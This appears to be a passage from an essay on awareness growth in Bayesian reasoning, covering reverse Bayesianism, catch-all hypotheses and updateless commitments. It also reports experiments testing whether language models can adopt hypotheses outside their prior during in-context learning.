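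Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the cinema-goer gives thrillers and comedies equal probability before thinking about how difficult the language is. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so the cinema-goer now thinks the language is 80% likely to be easy. If 70% of films with easy language are thrillers and 30% of the others are, the probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62.

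A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this change into two steps. The cinema-goer first splits the possibilities without changing the old ratios, and then learns something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be a spontaneous learning event with no obvious cause. That objection may be too strong, because a logical update also changes probabilities without new evidence. But if the second step can follow immediately, reverse Bayesianism may apply only to an intermediate belief that the cinema-goer never holds.

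Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases that pose a harder problem. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second, you expect a fair coin to land heads or tails with equal probability, and you assume that the tails side shows a lion. You then realize that some coins show Stonehenge instead. More than one assignment of probabilities could be reasonable after each discovery.

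| Who is singing? | Before | After | How does the coin land? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.2 | Tails, with Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

In the flat example, it seems right to keep the ratio between the landlord's probability and Bob's, so the probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the coin example, it seems right to keep the ratio between the probabilities of heads and tails, so only the lion becomes less probable. But the old probabilities have the same structure in both examples, so a rule that uses only those probabilities can't give both answers.

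Mahtani concludes that people already have attitudes towards some possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared housing would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend who knew the flat well would be astonished. Mahtani takes this as evidence that their prior attitudes differed, even if neither had thought about another tenant. For the coin, a conscious belief may be enough to explain the answer, because anyone who thinks the coin is fair expects heads half the time, whatever picture is on the other side.

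In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to these cases by separating changes in the set of possibilities from the assignment of probabilities to the new set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of how the set changes before we can state a rule for assigning the probabilities. The flat example shows why, because, as Mahtani notes, the possibility of another tenant refines "a tenant is singing" but expands "the landlord or Bob is singing".

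### Evidence nobody had foreseen

People often discover a possibility and learn something about it at the same time. Piermont extends Bayes' rule to such cases. For example, a patient assigns probability 1/2 to having disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He can't condition on this directly because he had no prior probability for C2. Under Piermont's rule, he first divides C's probability between the variants and then conditions as usual.

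| Disease | Original | After dividing C | After ruling out C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C1 | C: 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C2 | | 1/8 | 0 |

The rule does not require an even division. If C2 had received 1/5 of the total probability, A would end at 5/8, B at 5/16 and C1 at 1/16. Under any division, A remains twice as probable as B, and neither becomes less probable than before. For refinement, reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the patient discovers the variants but learns nothing that rules one out.

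The rule hardly constrains beliefs if the evidence cuts across every old possibility. Suppose the forecaster with only rain and dry weather in mind discovers air pressure and learns at the same time that it is rising. The forecaster could divide the old probabilities like this:

| | Pressure falling | Pressure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Dry | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The rows still add up to 0.6 and 0.4. But after conditioning on rising pressure, the probability of rain is only 0.01/0.40, or 0.025. Splitting the same totals differently could have raised it to almost 1. Piermont calls such evidence a paradigm shift, because it can change the probability of everything the person had previously considered.

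Piermont also accepts that a discovery alone can sometimes be evidence. For example, a card player who thinks an opponent is irrational may discover that the game has a second variant. Even without learning its rules, the player may reasonably suspect that the opponent is playing that variant well.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Another approach is to reserve some probability from the beginning for "something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. The forecaster could start with 0.54 for rain, 0.36 for dry weather and 0.1 for anything else. On thinking of snow, the forecaster might divide the 0.1 into 0.07 for snow and 0.03 for whatever remains. This refines an existing possibility instead of expanding the total space of possibilities.

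The usual complaint about the catch-all is that nobody can say how well it fits the evidence. Suppose someone assigns prior probabilities of 0.495 to the fair coin, 0.495 to the 90% coin, and 0.01 to the catch-all, then sees twenty perfectly alternating tosses. If the catch-all makes this sequence as probable as the fair coin does, its posterior is only about 2%. If it makes the probability of the sequence one in a thousand, its posterior is about 95%. The correct likelihood depends on hypotheses the person has not yet thought of. The likelihoods of the stated hypotheses are known, so the person can still compare the two coins.

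Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all always makes sense to the person who is supposed to believe it. "Something else" means everything outside the stated alternatives, so understanding it would apparently require some grasp of the full set of possibilities. They accept that people can have beliefs about vague or abstract propositions, but see no clear reason why rationality should always require a catch-all.

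*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that some hypotheses are missing but not which ones. Because the agent can't move probability to hypotheses it can't identify, it estimates how likely each action is to produce a surprise and how valuable it would be to learn something unforeseeable. These estimates can guide exploration without a likelihood for every possible observation.

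### De Canson's defense of ordinary Bayesianism

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the complaint about the catch-all wrongly assumes that if we don't know what a hypothesis contains, we know nothing about it. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. Even if they have thought only of novels and poetry collections, they have good reason to expect something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false can have good reason to believe that nobody has formulated the correct theory yet.

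It can also be hard to assign probabilities to possibilities we fully understand. Someone may know exactly what novels and poetry collections are but have no idea which of them a friend would choose. De Canson therefore argues that this difficulty can't be a reason to reject catch-alls in particular.

These examples show that evidence can bear on a catch-all, but they don't give the likelihood of twenty alternating tosses under it. Reasonable people could still disagree widely about that number. De Canson's argument depends only on the weaker point that similar uncertainty affects ordinary hypotheses, so it doesn't solve the practical problem of updating on detailed data.

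De Canson also argues that ordinary Bayesianism requires the catch-all even for someone whose awareness will never grow. A person who can believe that the book is a novel or a poetry collection must also have a probability for the negation of that belief, "something else", which is the catch-all. When the person thinks of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else again". On this refinement view, awareness always grows by a person becoming able to tell more possibilities apart.

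This makes the contrast with updating less sharp. The new possibility can get its probability from the part of the old space that already covered it. After the split, the person can condition on new evidence as usual. So showing that a model's total space of possibilities stays fixed is not enough to show that fixed weights exclude awareness growth.

Refinement still differs from conditioning, which calculates the new probabilities from the old ones and the evidence, because refinement also needs a number that the old probabilities do not contain, such as snow's share of the 0.1. The refinement view also does not cover someone who wrongly believes that every possible book is either a novel or a poetry collection, because that person has no catch-all to split. De Canson treats this as a case of logical omniscience, the problem that Bayesian theory expects people to recognize every necessary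 truth.

### Commitments made before the idea occurred

The distinction matters in practice for an agent that commits to a policy in advance. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior and keeps to it when evidence arrives. Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what such an agent should do if it later thinks of something its prior left out. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before considering all the relevant possibilities.

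The example is a game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her policy perfectly. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if neither does and they crash. If she waits to see the opponent's move, she will swerve whenever the opponent dares, because −1 is better than −10. The opponent can predict this and dare. But if Alice commits to daring whatever happens, a normal opponent will swerve.

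Suppose that with probability p the opponent is "crazy" and dares regardless of Alice's policy. Committing to dare gives her an expected payoff of −10p. The alternative policy, swerving if the opponent dares, always gives −1, so the commitment is better only if p is below 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy opponents. She commits to daring, sees her opponent dare, and only then realizes that such opponents may exist. A closed-minded agent would ignore this possibility, keep its commitment and crash, whereas an open-minded agent would ask what prior probability it should have given crazy opponents and adopt the policy that would have been best under that prior.

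This revision differs from conditioning. If Alice's revised prior for a crazy opponent is 0.05, the commitment had an expected payoff of −0.5, so she keeps it even though she is about to crash. An ordinary Bayesian would condition on the opponent's move and swerve. If her revised prior is 0.2, the commitment had an expected payoff of −2, and Alice swerves too. If she had known about crazy opponents from the start and given them probability 0.05, the opponent's move would have been ordinary evidence. Her policy would already have allowed for it, and she would have had no reason to revise her prior.

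Such a rule is still needed under the refinement view. Suppose Alice had initially given "some other kind of opponent" a probability of 0.2. Thinking of crazy opponents might not change that total, but until she thought of them, she couldn't have known that they would always dare. Refinement can therefore change which policy is best without changing any of the old probabilities.

Open-mindedness can also make Alice easier to exploit. A normal opponent might dare in order to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. With a revised prior of 0.2, Alice would then get −1 against an opponent who would otherwise have swerved. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes a similar concern about applying reverse Bayesianism in strategic settings, where an opponent may have a motive to expand someone's awareness.

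Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy according to its revised prior. They prefer following the best policy, because avoiding exploitation would give Alice an expected payoff of −2 instead of −1. They leave open how she should choose the revised prior. Treating normal and crazy opponents as equally probable would give each a probability of 0.5, well above the threshold of 1/10. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't specify what probability to give a new possibility.

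## Does fixing the weights fix the space of possibilities?

If a model's weights stay the same while it reads a prompt, it may seem obvious that the prompt can't give it a new possibility. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The weights do not change during a prompt.
2. Fixed weights assign a probability to every string of tokens, which is the product of the next-token probabilities.
3. Each prediction is a conditional probability under that distribution.

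It concludes that all change during a prompt is conditioning and none of it is awareness growth.

The full argument is a reconstruction, but its premises have been published. The first premise is part of the definition of in-context learning. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) defines a language model as a distribution over strings, and *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (2023) describes how models calculate string probabilities by conditionalization. Xie and colleagues rely on the third premise when they treat in-context learning as a question about the conditional distribution of outputs given prompts.

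### A model with two tokens

Suppose a model has only the tokens "rain" and "dry" and predicts two-day weather records. It gives rain a probability of 0.6 on the first day, 0.7 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one.

| Record | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 |
| rain, dry | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| dry, rain | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| dry, dry | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |

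After a rainy first day, conditioning gives a dry second day a probability of 0.18/(0.42 + 0.18), or 0.3. This is the probability the model originally gave "dry" after "rain", because the division undoes the multiplication. The same would happen with any next-token probabilities. Even if the model gave "dry" a probability of 0.999 after "rain" for no good reason, it would still be conditioning on its own distribution.

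The second premise needs a small correction when text length is unlimited. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* notes that next-token probabilities do not always define a distribution over finite strings. For example, suppose a model stops with probability 1/4 after the first token, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. The probability that it never stops is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only 1/2. The argument still holds if the distribution also includes infinite strings.

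### Strings are not hypotheses about the world

The conclusion holds for strings by definition, but awareness growth is about which possibilities a learner can conceive of. Two forecasters could both produce the weather table, one by thinking about weather fronts that last several days and the other by noticing that one day tends to resemble the next. If the second forecaster then learned about fronts, her awareness would grow even if her table stayed the same.

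The argument would also apply to people. A table could list what Columbus would have expected next after every possible sequence of experiences, including those that would have made him think of a new continent. Multiplying these expectations along each sequence gives it a probability, and each of his later expectations is a conditional probability under that distribution. The argument would therefore imply that Columbus could never have become aware of anything new.

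The table already includes the effects of changes in Columbus's brain, so it doesn't matter here that a model's weights stay fixed. Similarly, a training algorithm and a set of random starting weights form a fixed procedure that turns the text so far into a prediction. If the argument worked, pretraining couldn't add any possibilities to an untrained network either. These comparisons are also reconstructions, and they show only that fixed dispositions can't rule out awareness growth, not that prompts cause it.

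Wu has published a related but narrower claim, that updating presupposes concepts it can't supply. Wu uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. An updating rule can describe the revision but can't explain how the person got the concepts of those colors. Wu accepts that a larger system could both update and build new concepts.

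A learner may even gain a concept within a fixed formal language. Wu's example is a model of causal learning by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011), in which one symbol starts without a meaning and comes to mark interventions as the model learns laws that contain it. The concept is new to the learner if having it means being able to use it, but not if having it only means that the language could express it. Like Wu's fixed language, the set of strings available to a language model includes statements of theories that the model may never be able to use.

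### A positive probability is not a prior

A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, apart from rounding, so every string also has a positive probability. This doesn't mean that every rule is in the hypothesis space. For example, someone who considers only a fair coin gives every alternating sequence of tosses a positive probability, but gives the rule of strict alternation a prior of zero. The probability of the alternating sequence then halves with every toss and eventually falls below any positive number. If the rule had a positive prior w, the probability of the sequence it predicts would never fall below w, however many tosses there were.

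A model's string probabilities are also not enough to determine its hypothesis space of latent tasks. The weather table could come from a single hypothesis, with nothing to infer, or from four hypotheses that each determine the weather on both days, with the table's four probabilities as their priors. Both give the same predictions. The table can't be a mixture of independent and identically distributed draws, because "rain, dry" and "dry, rain" have different probabilities, and language models fail the same test of exchangeability. To identify the hypothesis space, researchers have to propose a set of tasks and then find evidence that the model uses it.

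### Could a prior leave nothing out?

A defender of the closed-space view might say that a fixed prior does no harm if it is broad enough. Ray Solomonoff proposed a very broad one in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run, and a program of ℓ bits gets a prior of 2^−ℓ, the probability of generating those bits with fair coin tosses. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) describes this as a prior over every computable string, updated with each new symbol. If a program for strict alternation takes 20 bits, its prior is about one in a million, and a long enough alternating sequence will make it probable. More generally, if the shortest program for a source has K bits, the predictor's total expected squared error is at most K × ln 2, even over an endless sequence.

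Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks to approximate this predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and used the outputs as training sequences. Larger networks predicted these sequences better, and transformers trained on the sequences did slightly better on other algorithmic tasks. But each program could run for only 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and write 256 symbols, so the training prior left out anything that needed more. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal predictors.

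*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) supports the defense more directly. A transformer trained only on artificial sequences, each in a new "language", could learn in context to predict natural language. A prior built without any human language can evidently cover some of the structure of human languages.

The main reply to the defense is that computation is limited. No program can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out that even estimating the length of the shortest program for a string is uncomputable in general, and argues that this measure is therefore inadequate by itself as a foundation for computational learning.

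No computable predictor can give every computable rule a positive prior. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction in the 1960s. For any computable predictor, a computable rule can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a token to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor loses at least one bit on every token, so its total loss grows without limit. If the rule had a positive prior w, the total loss would be at most log₂(1/w) bits, so the rule's prior must be zero.

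A language model with fixed weights is a computable predictor, so its hypothesis space must leave out some computable rules. The missing rules may not matter in practice, since the obvious program for the rule constructed in the proof contains the entire network. But a missing rule can also be very simple. For the learner with the fair coin and the 90% coin, the construction produces an endless run of tails, because that learner always gives heads a probability above 0.5.

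Training adds another problem because a network only approximates the ideal predictor for its training data. Suppose its expected total loss is η bits above the ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that this can add squared error proportional to η/w on a task with prior w. Under Solomonoff's prior, η/w is roughly η × 2^K for a K-bit task. If η is 0.001, this is about 1 for a 10-bit task and about a million for a 30-bit task.

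Their proof relies on the fact that errors on rare text barely change the average loss. Suppose an opening text is certain under one task but has an overall probability of one in a million. A predictor that guessed blindly on the 1,000 binary symbols after that opening would add at most 0.001 bits to its expected loss, even though it would guess every one of those symbols whenever that task came up.

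This is a worst case. Li and Teng also prove that the extra squared error, averaged over tasks in proportion to their priors, is only proportional to η. They show that such a bad predictor can exist, but not that training tends to produce one. Broad training data is therefore a reason to expect good performance on common kinds of task, but it doesn't guarantee that a model can learn every rare one. The regression networks trained on many tasks erred in the opposite direction, with an effective prior broader than the one in their data.

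### Definitions that a model writes for itself

A model can also add text to its own context. Suppose a model sees twenty alternating tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.5 if it has to answer at once. If it can write a note first, it has a 30% chance of writing "the coin alternates" and then giving heads a probability of 0.99. Otherwise it stays at 0.5. Its average forecast after writing a note is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.647.

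The model conditions on its string distribution with or without the note, since the two forecasts follow different strings. But the note contains no information about the coin beyond the tosses already seen, so a Bayesian reasoning about the coin would not treat it as evidence, and the forecast should stay the same. A model can therefore condition perfectly on strings and still change its forecast in a way that conditioning on the tosses doesn't explain. The change could be a logical update or awareness growth, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. This example is a reconstruction, not a published experiment.

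Like other written reasoning, definitions might also let a model follow rules too complicated for a single pass through the network. If a model defines a new term and uses it to solve problems it could not solve before, it has gained a concept by Wu's standard of use, even though the language can express nothing it couldn't express before. The gain lasts only while the definition stays in the context.

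A model that can use a definition from its user may be unable to come up with that definition itself. Wu describes a similar case, in which two systems classify perfectly when an experimenter puts the right setting into their memory. When they have to work out the setting from an example, one still succeeds but the other is right only half the time, even though both calculate the same posterior.

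### Which limits are a matter of fact?

The weights determine what a model would predict after every possible text. If we specify how to divide the model's distribution over strings into tasks, they also determine which tasks have a positive prior. A prompt can't change either. But we need experiments to find out which rules a model can learn from a prompt of realistic length, which concepts it can produce unaided, and whether it can use those concepts to answer new questions.

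Misra (2025), in *Language models*, predicts that a model trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive relativity, even with unlimited computing power, because it can't create a new conceptual structure. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that generative AI lacks a mechanism for producing new explanatory hypotheses. The fact that a model's weights are fixed doesn't establish either claim, since any such model assigns positive probability to a text that sets out relativity. The claims depend on whether the model would realistically write that text and recognize its merits.

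Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran an early test of this kind in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, showed it example Python programs, and gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples, so this is weak evidence that it acquired new concepts. The training data also contained some later text by mistake, and the model knew about the United Nations. A model with cleaner training data and an earlier cutoff could test Misra's prediction.

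Such tests should not treat every new result as a new concept. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but the AI found hidden connections between existing ones. The proof shows that a system can make a major discovery without new concepts, so it is not evidence that AI can form them.

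## Can a test tell a small prior from a missing hypothesis?

A learner that is slow to adopt a new rule may have given the rule a tiny prior, or may not have it among its hypotheses. At first, the two cases look almost identical. Suppose two learners expect a fair coin, but one gives strict alternation a prior of one in a million and the other gives it zero. After ten alternating tosses, the first learner's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5005 and the second's is 0.5. Their forecasts differ clearly only after about twenty tosses.

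A test therefore has to follow a learner as evidence accumulates and compare its responses with those each prior would produce. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test. Small transformers behave in it like Bayesians with a particular prior, which in some cases is zero. Language models behave neither like Bayesians with a positive prior nor like Bayesians with a prior of zero.

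### Thresholds and intervals

In the Structural Revision Environment, a sequence consists of inputs from 1 to 16, each labeled 0 or 1. Most sequences follow a threshold rule, which gives label 1 to every input at or above some number. A quarter follow an interval rule, which gives label 1 only to inputs between a lower and an upper bound. To a learner that knows only threshold rules, an interval rule looks like a threshold rule that fails for the highest inputs.

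Such failures can also have other causes. In every sequence, 8% of the labels are flipped at random. In 20% of sequences, one or two inputs are permanent exceptions to a threshold, and in 15% the threshold moves partway through. To compare these causes fairly, the researchers generate sequences in groups of four, one of each kind, with the same inputs and the same random flips. There are only 7,352 possible hidden states, so they can calculate the exact posterior.

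In the paper's main example, sixteen observations fit a threshold at 4, except that input 15 was labeled 0 both times it appeared. Input 16 has not appeared yet. An interval from 4 to 14 and a threshold at 4 with an exception at 15 would both explain these labels. The interval has a prior of 0.25/120, or 0.0021, because there are 120 possible intervals. The threshold with the exception has a prior of about 0.0005. Both fit the data equally well, so the interval remains about four times as probable. Over all the possibilities, interval rules get a posterior of 0.71 and rules with exceptions get 0.21.

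If interval rules had a prior of 0.02 instead of 0.25, the same data would give them a posterior of 0.13, and a prior of 0.005 would give 0.04. After one odd input, a learner with such a small prior is hard to distinguish from one that has no interval rules. A second odd input, say 14, multiplies the odds of an interval over exceptions by about 16, because a second independent exception is improbable but a slightly shorter interval explains both inputs. A learner with a small prior therefore responds weakly at first, but its response quickly becomes strong as more odd inputs arrive.

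### Kappa and its curves

To measure the response, Li and colleagues use pairs of histories that fit the threshold rules equally well but differ in their evidence for an interval. With a threshold at 4, for example, history A might have odd labels at 14 and 15, which one interval explains. History B might have them at 7 and 10, among inputs with normal labels, where no interval does. The learner then predicts the label of an input it has not seen, such as 16. The matched-pair measure κ (kappa) compares its predictions with those of a Bayesian who knows the environment's true probabilities:

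κ = (learner's log-odds after A − learner's log-odds after B) / (Bayesian's log-odds after A − Bayesian's log-odds after B)

κ uses the log-odds of the label that the interval rule predicts. Suppose the Bayesian gives this label a probability of 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, while the learner gives it 0.4 and 0.3. The log-odds differ by 2.77 for the Bayesian and 0.44 for the learner, so κ is 0.16. A learner with only threshold rules would predict almost the same after both histories, so its κ would be about 0.

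Each prior for interval rules implies its own curve of κ against the number of odd inputs. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences with different shares of interval rules and compared the transformers with these curves. The table also includes two 7-billion-parameter language models from the open OLMo 3 family.

| Learner | κ with one odd input | κ with more odd inputs |
|---|---|---|
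| Small transformer, 25% interval rules in training | 0.99 | 0.99 with five |
| Small transformer, 2% interval rules | 0.33 | 0.95 with four |
| Small transformer, no interval rules | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3 Base | 0.41 | 0.58 with five |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 0.17 | 0.37 with five |

The small transformers follow the curves of their training priors. With a prior of 0.02, for example, the exact Bayesian value of κ is 0.35 with one odd input and 1.00 with four. A small prior therefore produces a late but steep rise in κ, so such a rise is not by itself a sign that the learner has acquired a new hypothesis.

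### A step at the edge

The second sign is where the response occurs. A Bayesian with interval rules changes its predictions mainly for inputs above the interval's upper end. Its response has a step of about one log-odds unit there, and a smaller prior makes this step smaller but does not remove it.

A Bayesian learner without interval rules also reacts to the odd labels, but attributes them to a shift in the threshold. If inputs 14 and 15 now have label 0, the threshold may have risen from 4 to near the top of the range. That would also change the labels of inputs such as 8, which would stay the same under an interval from 4 to 13. The learner's predictions therefore change well below the edge, with no step. The small transformer trained without interval rules behaved this way.

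### Language models fit neither description

Li and colleagues ran the test on 14 checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These included Tülu 3, a version of Llama with different further training. The models read the sequence either on its own or after eight examples, which either had threshold rules or came from the full mixture.

With three odd inputs, κ was between 0.09 and 0.43, whereas any prior of at least 0.005 would put it above 0.80. Smaller priors don't fit either, because none of the 126 curves, one for each combination of model, context and text format, followed the curve of any prior. General caution in the models' predictions can't explain the low values. On sequences with only a threshold and noise, the log-odds of OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, were about 95% as steep as those of a Bayesian with threshold rules,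 but its κ with three odd inputs was 0.29.

The models also showed no clear step, but this result is less precise. For OLMo 3 Base reading the sequence alone, the estimated step was 0.24 (95% interval −0.52 to 1.08), and the top of the interval is close to the Bayesian value of 1.12. The response well below the edge is better evidence. It averaged 2.25 units of log-odds for OLMo 3 Base and −0.12 for the Bayesian.

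In these respects, the models resemble a learner without interval rules. But such a learner would have a κ of zero, and the models' κ was positive. Li and colleagues found that after examples, the response faded with distance from the odd inputs, as if each odd label affected the predictions for nearby inputs. This would produce a positive κ without any interval hypothesis, because the odd inputs in history A are nearer to the input being predicted.

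A model that fits none of the curves could still be Bayesian. The curves vary the prior probability of interval rules but keep the environment's other assumptions, such as the noise level and the number of exceptions. A Bayesian learner that expected labels to change gradually across inputs would also react mostly near the odd inputs and show no step. The results rule out one family of Bayesian explanations but don't show which hypotheses the models use.

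How a model receives its evidence also matters. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, tested how much new tosses changed the estimates of a coin's bias given by nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. If all biases are equally probable at the start, one head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give a forecast of 0.5, but one more head raises the first forecast to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. The researchers could therefore calculate from the change in a model's estimate how many tosses its earlier estimate was worth.

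A Bayesian would update equally on 64 tosses whether the prompt listed them or gave only the totals. The language models updated as much as a Bayesian would on 20 to 53 tosses when given a list, and on 9 to 151 when given the totals. When they first wrote down the counts while reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 for both. So without written reasoning, a model can update slowly because of how the evidence is presented, even without a strong prior. In the interval test, Li and colleagues varied how they wrote the inputs and labels, but every format listed the observations one by one.

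### Hiding a hypothesis by further training

A trained network can also come close to losing a hypothesis. Li and colleagues took small transformers trained with 25% interval rules and gave them another 20,000 training steps on sequences without interval rules. The prior on interval rules implied by their predictions fell from 0.25 to 10^−7.4, or about one in 25 million. The networks then reacted to intervals seven observations later than a Bayesian with the original prior, but no later than one with the new prior. The smaller prior can therefore explain the delay without a change in how the networks weighed evidence.

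In a second version of the experiment, the researchers rewarded the networks for the probability they placed on the observed label. This objective favors extreme predictions. It multiplied the scale of the log-odds by eight to ten but did not change the implied prior.

The activations still contained much of the evidence for interval rules. A linear decoder explained 84% of the variance in the exact log-odds of an interval, compared with 90% in networks that were still trained on intervals. When the researchers restored the original training data, the old prior and behavior returned within 200 to 600 steps, whereas the original training had taken 60,000. This suggests that the networks had kept most of what they needed to recognize an interval. A stronger test would measure how quickly the network that was never trained on intervals could learn them.

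κ alone can't separate a hypothesis that a network still computes but doesn't use from one it never computes. Li and colleagues tried adding vectors to the activations of the retrained networks. This brought back part of the response, but also caused false reactions to ordinary threshold sequences.

The prior's collapse may depend on the amount of training. The researchers added small sets of weights to OLMo 3 Base and Llama 3.1 Base and trained these weights on just 16,384 sequences. Leaving out interval rules then only halved the implied prior, from 0.35 to about 0.17.

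### When is a richer family worth its price?

The learner in this environment also decides whether to change its predictor. It starts with one that assumes a threshold, which may move once. It can pay to replace this with a predictor that covers every kind of sequence, and the price represents the extra computation needed to consider more hypotheses. For a lower price, it can patch the predictor by keeping a separate record for one odd input. It can also keep the predictor as it is, or pay a little to see the next label before deciding.

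Evidence alone can't settle whether to expand or stay, because the choice also depends on the number of predictions. In the example with odd labels at input 15, expanding raises the expected log score by about 0.21 per prediction compared with staying. Over 30 predictions, the gain is about 6.3, which is more than a penalty of 4 for expanding. With the same gain per prediction, ten predictions would add only 2.1, so staying would be better. The learner's belief in an interval is 0.71 in both cases.

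The other options matter as well. These are the expected scores with 30 predictions left and input 16 coming next:

| Action | Price | Expected score after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | −15.62 |
| Expand | 4 | −13.32 |
| Patch input 15 | 0.5 | −12.86 |
| Wait for the label of input 16 | 0.1 | −12.53 |

Waiting is best because an interval ending at 14 and an exception at 15 predict different labels for input 16. If the next input were 2, where all the explanations predict the same label, waiting would not help and expanding would be best.

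Patching and expanding fit the odd labels about equally well. The advantage of an interval rule is that it also predicts labels for inputs the patch doesn't cover. Expanding therefore beats patching roughly when

uncovered inputs × loss per prediction from each × predictions left > price of expanding − price of patching

A very low price can make expansion worthwhile even without evidence of an interval. At a price of 0.5 with 40 predictions left, Li and colleagues' near-optimal reference policy expands in 98% of sequences that contain only a threshold and noise.

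Small transformers learned this decision well, even when they were rewarded only for the final score and never shown the right action. They lost 0.04 to 0.09 nats per sequence relative to the reference policy, compared with 1.19 for a rule that expanded whenever the evidence passed a fixed level.

### What reasoning repairs

Li and colleagues presented the decision to the language models as a game, with the observations, prices and number of remaining rounds in the prompt. Without reasoning, the models' choices barely depended on the observations. In the OLMo 3 Instruct series, the average probability of expanding differed by at most 0.01 between the four kinds of sequence.

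The models' predictions responded to the odd labels. In cases where the reference policy expands, the predictions had moved towards the interval rule 53% to 65% of the time. But for ten of the thirteen models, expanding was never the most probable action in these cases. Pointing out the failed predictions did not help. A full description of the environment did not help either. It raised Qwen 3 8B's probability of expanding from 0.015 to 0.712, but raised it just as much when the sequence followed a threshold.

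The researchers then stated the expected gain per round in the prompt. Eleven of the thirteen models expanded more often when the gain was larger, but largely ignored the price and the number of rounds. Reasoning corrected this. On a scale where 1 means weighting the price correctly relative to the gain, Qwen 3 8B scored 1.12 and two versions of OLMo 3 Think scored 0.99 and 0.85.

Even with reasoning, Qwen 3 8B did not work out the gain from the observations. It typically wrote about 14,000 tokens before deciding, yet its probability of expanding was 0.08 for interval sequences and 0.04 for matching threshold sequences. The reference policy expands in 53% and 2% of these cases. The two OLMo models did not finish reasoning within their limit of 8,192 tokens, so the result with reasoning comes from one model. Five OLMo models with 32 billion parameters also failed to separate the two kinds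 of sequence when they answered without reasoning. The study did not include the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Opening a family is not thinking of one

Even a perfect score on this decision would not show that a model had thought of interval rules. The model reads in the prompt that a "full predictor" exists and can express patterns that a single boundary can't. It can choose this predictor, and get the interval rules ready-made, without knowing what they are. Li and colleagues describe the choice as paying for access to a family that the environment already contains.

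They also constructed a policy that tracks simple statistics, such as how many inputs repeatedly have odd labels, and never represents an interval. It lost only 0.24 nats per sequence relative to the reference policy, so a policy evidently doesn't need to have a better theory to determine when to look for one.

Qwen 3 8B's written reasoning is more relevant to whether it considered the new rule. The words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer than 1% of its reasoning texts, which mostly treated the odd labels as exceptions to one boundary. It might have described an interval in other words, but the texts give little sign of this.

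*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) discusses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. Li and colleagues prove a counterpart for their environment, showing that expanding at no cost never lowers the expected score. But calculating the value of expanding requires the richer family's prior and predictions, and a person who has not thought of that family has neither.

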